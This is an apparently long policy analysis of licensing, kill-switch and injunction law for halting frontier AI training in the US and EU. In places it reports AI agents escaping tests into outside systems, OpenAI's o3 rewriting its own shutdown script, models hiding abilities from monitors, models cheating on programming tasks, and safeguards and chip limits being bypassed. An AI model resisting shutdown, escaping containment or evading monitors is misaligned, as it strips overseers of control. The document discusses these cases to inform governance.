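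The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a system that displayed any one of them would be unlawful to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The six include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

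Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw models already in use. It cites the sponsors' press release, which described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. The objection is convincing as a reading of the wording. "Greatly accelerate" leaves room for argument, but "automate" sets no minimum amount, and most chatbots can deceive someone if a user asks them to write a convincing lie.

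A ban on characteristics also differs from a licence because nobody can check before a run whether the model will display one of the six, so the official must again prove what a system can do. A chartered company that followed its approved plan might discover halfway through that its system was unlawful, under a law with prison terms of up to 20 years. That would give it a reason to test less. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which partly addresses this problem. A clearer law would define each characteristic by a named test and a score, and protect a company that promptly stopped training and reported a bad result.

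The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress where it was introduced, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, and Wilkins reports growing support for the bill, though it is unclear whether moderate members will back it. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design and build better AI. The current bill uses that term once without defining it, so a narrower version would need to define it carefully.

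### Bills that act at deployment

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed licensing advanced models in a 2023 legislative outline. The bill they introduced in September 2025, S. 2938, is milder. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would set up a testing programme within 90 days, and nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without complying with it. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's penalty for developing a frontier model without a filing.

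Testers would attack a model's safeguards with techniques at least as strong as the ones people use in the real world. Some of the tests would be classified, and the department would report the results to the developer. The bill requires developers to take part in the programme before deploying a model but appears to set no minimum result, so a company could receive an alarming report and still release its model.

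S. 2938 covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. This requirement protects companies from an official who keeps expanding the law, but it would slow the response if dangerous models became cheaper to train. H.R. 10538, by contrast, lets its secretary adjust the threshold.

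The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could still lead to licensing. According to its text on congress.wiki, the secretary would have 360 days after enactment to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, and the programme would develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. Until Congress acted on those recommendations, developers could train any model.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to deal with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks from frontier models. The bill, archived by ETO AGORA as *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), includes a finding that the government may lack the authority to respond adequately to extreme risks and a statement that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the industry. Its sponsors introduced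 it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

### Drug trials and nuclear reactors

How long a licensing system delays an applicant depends partly on whether the applicant may proceed if the regulator does not respond. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its animal studies, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a delay, known as a "clinical hold". An ethics board must also approve the trial.

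The FDA can impose a hold if the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. The agency therefore doesn't have to prove that a drug is dangerous. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has another 30 days to respond. It can also halt a trial already under way. Although approval is the default, Lapteva and Pariser (2016) found that the agency put about 9 percent of one year's new applications on hold.

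Reactor builders must wait for explicit permission, however long it takes. Kairos Power, a California company, applied in late 2021 to build a small test reactor in Tennessee and received its construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in December 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set an 18-month limit for deciding on new reactors.

A two-year review would effectively ban a planned AI training run, because the run's design and chips would be out of date before the regulator decided. A 30-day review would fit into the planning stage. But the FDA's 30-day deadline works partly because early trials are small, participants have consented, and the agency already has animal data. Training runs are large, and people outside the company have not agreed to bear the risk.

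The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can issue a construction permit while some safety questions are still open, if the applicant has a research programme that should resolve them before the reactor is finished. The unfinished reactor cannot melt down in the meantime because it has no fuel in it. A half-trained AI model, however, may already be able to write working attack software, so a training licence that left questions open would need to set points during the run at which the company had to stop and answer them.

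A legislature could combine the two timetables. A run only slightly larger than one the agency had already reviewed could begin if the agency did not object within 30 days, while a run ten times larger would need explicit approval. Most applications would then go through quickly, and the agency's few experts could spend their time on the runs whose results are hardest to predict.

### What compute thresholds miss

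Critics of licensing often begin by objecting that a fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with an eighth as many, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would not cover the newer model.

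Training after the main run causes a similar problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 model on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek made R1 by training an existing model further to reason through problems. The published sizes of the earlier model and its training data imply that training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Even with the later training included, the total was below both the 10²⁵ threshold in H.R. 10538 and the 10²⁶ threshold in S. 2938, so neither would have covered R1.

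Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that computing power is an imperfect measure of risk. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would base decisions about precautions on other evidence. This is a good answer to the complaint that large models may be harmless, since a harmless model would pass the closer look. But the filter would miss dangerous models trained with computing power below the threshold.

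Lowering the licensing threshold each year would cover more training runs, but it would also require more universities and small companies to get licences. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests regulating companies by features such as their spending on AI research. A licence tied to the company would cover its efficient models and later training as well as its largest runs, but would miss a small team that found a much cheaper training method.

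The threshold is still useful for the most advanced models. Companies with the most chips can also use better methods to train even more capable models, so new abilities will often appear first in very large runs. Licensing can delay those runs, but it is much less suited to preventing many smaller developers from reaching the same abilities a few years later.

### Delay, competition and expertise

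Waiting for a licence can be expensive. If a company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for a month costs about $144 million. But the company can usually use them to run existing models and small experiments while it waits, and it could apply for the licence before the chips arrive. The larger loss is the delay to whatever benefits the new model would bring. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, argues that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF (2026)). This is a strong argument against a pause with no fixed end but a weaker one against a 30-day review, since few medical benefits would be lost in a month.

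Licensing might also protect the largest companies from competition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models, and many critics suspected that he wanted to keep rivals out. The effect on competition depends considerably on how much computation a developer can use before needing a licence. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and 10²⁶ cost about $140 million. An application that cost $5 million to prepare would be a serious obstacle for a company spending $14 million on chips, while one spending $140 million can also pay for lawyers and safety engineers.

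A regulator could reduce the obstacle for newcomers by charging fees in proportion to the size of the training run and publishing sample applications. It could also accept a shorter safety case for training a model much smaller than those already on the market. Newcomers would still face some expense, and established companies would still have the advantage of knowing the officials.

The agency may be the weakest part of the scheme. Its reviewers, on government salaries, would have to understand unpublished methods better than anyone outside a few companies does. The FDA had a similar shortage of staff until 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies for reviews and use the money to hire more people. Reviews then became much faster. But an agency funded by fees may start to see applicants as customers, and money alone would not give an AI regulator the decades of experience that the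 FDA already had. This is a good reason to begin with notification and a few reviews, and to require approval only once the staff can judge an application.

### Moving abroad

A company that could not get a licence in the United States might train in another country. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, resist a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump describes AI development as a race that the United States is winning and must keep winning. H.R. 10538 would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

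Moving a large training run abroad is difficult because the company would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, a building with enough electricity, and engineers willing to relocate. American export controls already cover many of the chips, and Congress could require a licence to sell any model in the United States, including one trained abroad. H.R. 10538 would also ban funding a prohibited system, and that ban could apply to American investors in a foreign project.

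These measures would restrain American companies more than foreign ones. A Chinese developer with its own chips and customers would have no reason to apply for an American licence. This is a stronger objection to a long pause, which would give foreign developers time to catch up, than to a licence that most American applicants receive within weeks.

### Licences that chips enforce

Researchers have also designed licences that the chip itself enforces, a method they call offline licensing. The regulator issues a cryptographically signed permit for a particular chip and a set amount of use, such as a number of operations. The chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until it receives a new permit. The permit can arrive as a small file, so the chip does not need a constant connection to the regulator.

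An ordinary licensing law relies on an official to notice an unlicensed run and order the company to stop. With chip licences, the run would stop automatically when the licences expired, even if the company had hidden the data centre or ignored the order.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing*, designed a version that a manufacturer could install on existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. The chips would need to reject unauthorised firmware, block a return to older versions, and have a protected place to store the count. Based on public documents, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, appears to have these features. Petrie estimated that suitable chips could support the system within a year, but warned that someone with physical access and good equipment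 might defeat it.

Technical limits on chips have been bypassed before. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming chips with a limit that made them worse at mining cryptocurrency. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and miners later found their own way around it. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake would have a stronger motive than the miners did, but it would need a method that worked reliably on thousands of chips.

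Later designs are meant to make tampering harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate security processor that would share a tamper-detecting enclosure with the AI chip. The processor could check what the chip was doing as well as how much. Simple chip licences only count operations, which does not distinguish one forbidden training run from a million customers' ordinary requests. But the design requires new hardware, and replacing the chips already in data centres would take years.

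Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in its chips in August 2025, saying they would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack. The concern is reasonable, because a thief who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited permits, and a fault in the permit system could shut down hospitals and banks that depended on the same chips. The regulator could divide the key among several institutions and give essential services long permits, though longer permits would also give dishonest users more time to train.

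This research has produced detailed designs and some working components, but no government appears to license AI training through chips. For the next few years, officials would have to rely on applications, records and inspections. They could use chip licences at most as an extra safeguard for new hardware.

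## Government orders to stop or shut down a system

A licensed company may discover two months into a training run that its model can hack into a bank's computer systems. To stop the work that day, an official needs a stop order.

### How a stop order works

An agency usually goes through five steps. First, an event such as an incident report or a failed inspection triggers the agency's power to act. An official then makes a finding, preferably in writing, that identifies the danger and the evidence for it. The order states what the company must stop, how soon, and what would get the order lifted. Inspectors check that the company has obeyed. Finally, the company can ask the agency, an independent board or a court to review the decision.

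Review normally comes after the company has stopped work, so it can lose weeks to a mistaken order. Its main protections are the quality of the finding behind the order and the deadlines for review.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic shows what happens without those protections. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Rozenshtein explains that the Commerce Department can impose this requirement at once, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the department had found.

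The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a handful of minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. No independent party assessed which account was right before the models went offline. According to CEPA, a think tank, the letter came without warning or a transition period and hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks.

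### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would use the bill's powers through the government's cybersecurity agency.

Under the US House of Representatives text of the bill, the secretary has 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop inference (running the model to answer requests), cut off the model's users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the secretary must consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

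The secretary can issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
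- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second kind requires harm, so the secretary could act on a warning sign. But the sign must already have appeared, so a forecast that a model will become dangerous would not be enough. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, however, describes the power as covering any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

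Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. If a model hid a trivial action from a monitor, for example, the secretary could probably justify suspending some accounts but not shutting the model down for everyone.

The company then has to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. The department must verify this through an audit, remote data, an inspection or another forensic review. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the company restart the model if the order was a mistake. But it also means that a dangerous file still exists, and the bill sets no security standard for storing it.

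A company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. The secretary has five days to decide, after which an unanswered petition counts as refused. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, so a shutdown could last until the secretary or the judges ended it.

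### Why the Kill Switch Act barely reaches training

The act would be of little use against precursor development. It covers a company only if the company operates a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, offers that system to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would therefore not cover a laboratory that had never sold a model, and New York's revenue test leaves a similar gap.

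The revenue test might even exclude new products. Read literally, it is based on what the company earned from "such technology" last year, when a model released this spring had no revenue. The secretary could fix this by rule, because the bill provides for yearly updates to its definitions of covered companies and systems.

Broadband Breakfast notes that covered incidents must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exemption is partly sensible, because testers try to provoke bad behaviour and a company should not risk a shutdown for finding some. But developers test unfinished models constantly, so the exemption covers much of what an official might learn about a model before its release.

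The exemption is harder to apply when an agent breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the secretary could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agent reached another company's servers. The developer would answer that the agent was still carrying out its test. Lieu's office says that the bill addresses the problems this incident caused, but the text does not make clear whether it does.

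The bill could apply to a training run in one narrow case. A company already covered because of an older product might be training a new model by having it practise tasks on real computers when the model starts using the computers for a purpose nobody gave it. If a judge accepted that this was ordinary training rather than structured testing, the secretary could order the company to shut the new model down. Congress could make this power much more useful by extending it to any company that has started a large enough training run, and by ending the testing exemption when a test affects outsiders.

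### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is much better suited to stopping a training run. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

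This wording favours the government because it requires only the risk, not the harm, to be present. If a half-trained model could already design a pathogen and its weights sat on a poorly protected server, the secretary could argue that the risk already existed, even if a theft might be months away. A developer would reply that every capable model would then count as an emergency, and the bill does not settle which reading is correct.

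It is also unclear whether the bill covers a training run in its early stages. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a run that has reached 3 × 10²⁵ has not produced one. But the definition of a developer includes a company that has "initiated the training of" such a model, which suggests that Congress means to cover unfinished runs. Congress could resolve this with one clear sentence in the final text.

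The secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent to allow this. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a second order on substantially the same activity requires materially different facts.

A final order requires a full written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

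Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to apply for an expedited hearing. If it waits until the last day, the secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April. A final order issued on 14 April would run until 13 July. The developer could therefore lose more than four months, which is longer than many training runs, before the secretary had to renew the order. If it applied on the first day, it could get a decision by 31 March.

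At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information the secretary relied on. However, the bill does not say how much evidence is adequate, and it lets the secretary appoint the hearing officer. A sceptical company would see this as the secretary reviewing their own decision.

No court can suspend the provisional order before a final order is issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. After that, only the federal district court in Washington can hear a challenge. The court must set a timetable within 10 days, and can overturn the final order only if the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, the judge mainly asks whether the secretary had a reasonable basis for the decision.

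The bill lets the secretary limit an order to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or to the period when a named safeguard is missing. An order could, for instance, allow a run to continue once the company had moved the weights to a more secure building. The secretary must state the conditions for ending the order and lift it once they are met. A developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

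An order also binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer break it. An official could send a copy to the cloud company that rents out the chips, and the company would then have its own reason to stop the run. Section 8 covers development, deployment and internal use but does not mention storage, so the secretary could stop the run but probably could not order the partly trained weights deleted.

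Information may reach the secretary faster under the FRONTIER Act than under the Kill Switch Act, which gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier with continuing access to their records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This seems to be a response to the June letter. A future administration might still try to send a similar letter by citing espionage or trade, but the clause also covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. State officials could still use general laws,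 such as public nuisance, which another section of the bill preserves.

### The European Union's powers over models

Under the EU AI Act, officials can already take a model off the market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The rules for the most advanced models cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

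The official text of *Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about harm across the Union. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding.

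This procedure suits a regulator that expects to negotiate, because Article 93 has no provisional order and no deadlines. The evaluation could also take some time, although a regulation in force since 10 August sets out how providers must give access and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before August, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos only after the Commission had asked for months. Companies now have a strong reason to cooperate. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation or refusing a request for information "is finable on its own".

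The powers under the EU AI Act are weakest during training. The European Commission explains that the model rules apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. The act exempts research, testing and development before then, so officials cannot withdraw a model that is not yet on the market.

The summer's break-outs have raised questions about how far the exemption goes. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered outside systems during tests, and Google reported a similar case in September. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Some lawyers argue that the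 exemption covers such testing.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Publicly, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

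The Commission can reasonably answer the lawyers that the act's exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But the act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and these break-outs were unplanned. Even if the Commission's reading prevails, it would gain a way to demand safer testing from companies that sell in Europe, but no clear power to halt a training run.

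### Mines and aircraft

American officials have long had emergency powers of this kind in other industries. Under the Mine Act of 1977, a federal inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must order everyone out of the affected part of the mine. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before the operator can fix it. People needed to fix the problem may stay, and the order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger is gone.

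The operator has 30 days to ask an independent commission to cancel the order. The commission must offer a hearing promptly, but neither it nor a court can suspend the order while the case is pending. This is strict, but an inspector can usually support the finding with a measurement, and no comparable measurement exists for a partly trained AI model. For example, methane explodes at concentrations of roughly 5 to 15 percent in air, and an inspector can measure the level in seconds with a handheld meter.

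In aviation, the FAA can suspend or revoke an airline's or pilot's certificate immediately if it declares an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, to review whether the emergency exists. The board must rule on that question within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

The Kill Switch Act has the same three numbers but offers much less protection. The secretary who issued the order makes the five-day decision, whereas in aviation an outside board makes it. The Act gives the company 60 days to go to court, while the aviation board must finish the case within 60 days.

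| Power | Ground for the order | First review | How long the order lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Same secretary, within 5 days of a petition | No fixed limit |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Same secretary, within 30 days of an application | Up to 45 days, then 90, renewable |
| Mine withdrawal order | Imminent danger | Independent commission, promptly but with no fixed deadline | Until an inspector finds the danger gone |
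| Emergency action on an aviation certificate | Emergency affecting air safety | NTSB, within 5 days of a request | The suspension period, or permanently if revoked |

The FAA can also issue emergency orders about aircraft themselves. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the type's second fatal crash, and lifted the order 20 months later. Boeing kept building the aircraft until January 2020 and parked hundreds that it could not deliver. An AI developer could similarly keep training systems while it contested an order that covered only deployment.

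A drafter could combine the best parts of these laws by pairing FRONTIER's written findings and expiry dates with aviation's quick outside review. The difficult part would be finding a review board whose members understand frontier models but don't depend on the companies that build them.

### Who decides, what stops and on what grounds

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would activate them, what they would turn off, and when using them is justified. The two bills answer these questions differently and conflict in places.

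The Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act gives it to the Secretary of Commerce. Both answer to the president. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company might defy a Homeland Security order by citing the FRONTIER Act, under which no other law authorises such a restriction unless it expressly refers to section 8. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. Drafters could fix this with one line, but they would first have to decide which department should be in charge.

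A secretary might also use the power against a company the president dislikes. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter while the Pentagon was in a separate legal fight with Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act guards against this better than the Kill Switch Act because it requires written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and publication of final orders. But it does not require publication of provisional orders, which could cause most of the harm to a company.

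The Kill Switch Act is the least clear about what must be turned off, since it doesn't define "shut down". A company could reasonably ask whether it has to close one product, every version of the model, or the servers as well. Section 8 requires the secretary to name the models. An order then automatically covers modified versions and later models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs. Developers often use one model to write training material for the next, so an order against a single system could freeze most of a company's new work unless the secretary narrowed it.

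The Kill Switch Act sets a low threshold for justifying an order and relies on proportionality. Current models quite often pursue goals that their developers did not intend, even if only by cheating on a programming task, and each such case could count as loss of control. The FRONTIER Act sets a high threshold but lets the secretary meet it with a prediction. The FRONTIER Act's approach is better for precursor development, because the purpose is to act before an incident occurs.

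The sponsors' main argument is that no law currently guarantees that a developer can turn its own system off. Lieu's office says that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June because it had no better option. The office also cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a required shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares it to a car's brakes and expects companies with good controls to win more customers.

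This is a convincing case for having the capability, but a weaker one for the bill's rules on using it. Some critics reject even the capability. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. A remote shutdown system does give attackers a target, as kill switches in chips do. But a developer that serves a model from its own computers already has ways to turn it off, so the realistic question is how well to protect those controls.

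### Copied weights and dependent services

A shutdown order cannot reach copies of published weights that strangers already hold. The FRONTIER Act's rule on modified models does not help much, because it binds only the developer and people who knowingly work with the developer, not strangers who downloaded the weights.

Theft creates the same problem faster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. To stop the copying, the secretary would need to learn of the theft, make a finding and serve an order within that time.

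An order would still be of some use after someone had stolen a copy of the model. Running a model of that size takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and serving millions of people takes many thousands, so a thief could use the copy for a few serious crimes but would have trouble offering it to the public. Officials could ask cloud companies to look for the copy among their customers, and customer records like those SB 1047 would have required would help.

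Turning off a model does not undo its past actions. If an agent has installed malicious software on a hospital's network, that software keeps running after the developer stops inference. Investigators would need the agent's records to find out what it had done, which is a good reason for the Kill Switch Act's rule on preserving such records.

A capable model might interfere with its own shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes rewrote a script meant to turn it off, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The experiment was artificial, but it suggests that developers should put the off switch where the model cannot alter it, for example in a separate control system or the building's power supply. An inspector should also watch the company use the switch, because a written description would not show whether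 it works.

Dependence on a system may be harder to overcome than resistance to shutting it down. If hospitals used a model to check prescriptions and a power company used it to balance the grid, an immediate shutdown could injure people, and a secretary who knew this might hesitate until it was too late. The developer would also have a strong argument for delay, and each new customer that provided an essential service would strengthen it.

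The Kill Switch Act directs the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving users to a backup. A stronger rule would require essential services to keep a working alternative and practise switching to it, much as hospitals test their generators. An earlier version of the same model may be the easiest backup, but it will not help if it has the same fault. No hospital or power company relies on a model that is still being trained, so stopping a training run poses far less risk to the public than withdrawing a finished system.

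## Asking a court for an injunction

Neither stop-order bill is law, so an American official who wants to halt a training run today has to persuade a judge. Federal judges do not answer to the president, which removes much of the worry that a secretary would use the power against a disfavoured company. But the official has to argue from a forecast about an unfinished model, under rules that courts developed for strikes, zoning disputes and broken contracts.

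### Who may sue

To get an injunction against a company, the government needs a cause of action, which is a legal right it can enforce in court. It isn't enough that the company's work looks dangerous. A statute can create a cause of action by forbidding certain conduct and authorising an official to seek an injunction, as SB 1047 would have done. Without such a statute, the government has to rely on general law, such as public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. Judges sometimes stop a nuisance before it begins, but generally only if the injury is close to certain.

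Nuclear law offers a better model. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2280. Injunction proceedings*, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who has violated the atomic energy statutes or "is about to engage" in a violation. If an AI licensing law copied this wording, the government could sue a company before training started, once the company had installed the chips and scheduled a run without applying for a licence.

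### From the complaint to the permanent order

The government begins by filing a complaint and sworn statements. If it fears that the company will finish the run or copy the weights within days, it can also ask for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until the judge can hear both sides. A federal judge can issue this order without hearing from the company, but only if sworn facts clearly show immediate and irreparable injury. The federal rule, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, limits such an order to 14 days. The judge can renew it once for good cause, for up to another 14 days or longer if the company consents.

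To get a temporary restraining order, the government must show that harm is imminent. In 1977 a California district attorney sued the Synanon Foundation for running a private airport without a permit. According to Franson (1979), in *People v. Synanon Foundation, Inc*, the trial court refused a temporary restraining order because the district attorney had shown no injury that would occur before an ordinary hearing. It later granted a pretrial injunction. A government lawyer would likewise have to explain what a training run might do in the next two weeks, and a general fear of advanced AI would not help. Evidence that the company was about to publish the weights would help considerably.

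The next step is the preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial. *Rule 65. Injunctions and Restraining Orders* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires that the company be given notice first, and lets the judge bring the trial forward and combine it with the hearing. Combining them would suit a dispute over a training run, because the two sides would otherwise present the same experts twice. A company that loses can appeal at once, but it must obey the order meanwhile unless a court suspends it.

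At trial, the judge decides whether the government has proved its case by a preponderance of the evidence and, if so, whether to grant a permanent injunction. A permanent injunction outlasts the lawsuit, but the company can ask the judge to lift it if circumstances change, such as when the company obtains the licence it lacked.

At every stage, the order must state specifically what the company has to do or stop doing. Like an order under the FRONTIER Act, it also binds outsiders, such as a cloud provider, who knowingly help the company break it.

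### The federal four-part test

The Supreme Court's current test for a preliminary injunction comes from a dispute about whales. Environmental groups had sued to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California. Writing for the Court, Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, required a plaintiff to show four things:

- the plaintiff is likely to win the case
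- without the order, the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which a later award of money could not repair
- the balance of equities, a comparison of what each side stands to lose, favours the plaintiff
- an injunction is in the public interest

The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, and Roberts rejected that as too lenient. The stricter standard is a serious problem for an official who wants to stop precursor development. A government lawyer who honestly told the judge that a training run had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would seem to fail the second part of the test.

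Roberts noted, however, that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years, so the case did not involve a new activity "with completely unknown effects on the environment". The government could argue that training a much larger model is such an activity. But Roberts was discussing a statute that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act, so his remark would help the government most if an AI law also required a risk assessment before training and the company had skipped it.

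The groups lost because the Court thought the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed any harm to the animals. Roberts added that even if the groups finally won, that would not justify halting the exercises, because they were suing over a missing environmental study and stopping the sonar might endanger national security. A developer that builds models for the Pentagon could make the same argument. If it had failed to publish a safety framework, it would ask the judge to order publication and let it keep training its models. Judges also defer to senior officers about military needs, so the Defense Department's support could decide the case for either side.

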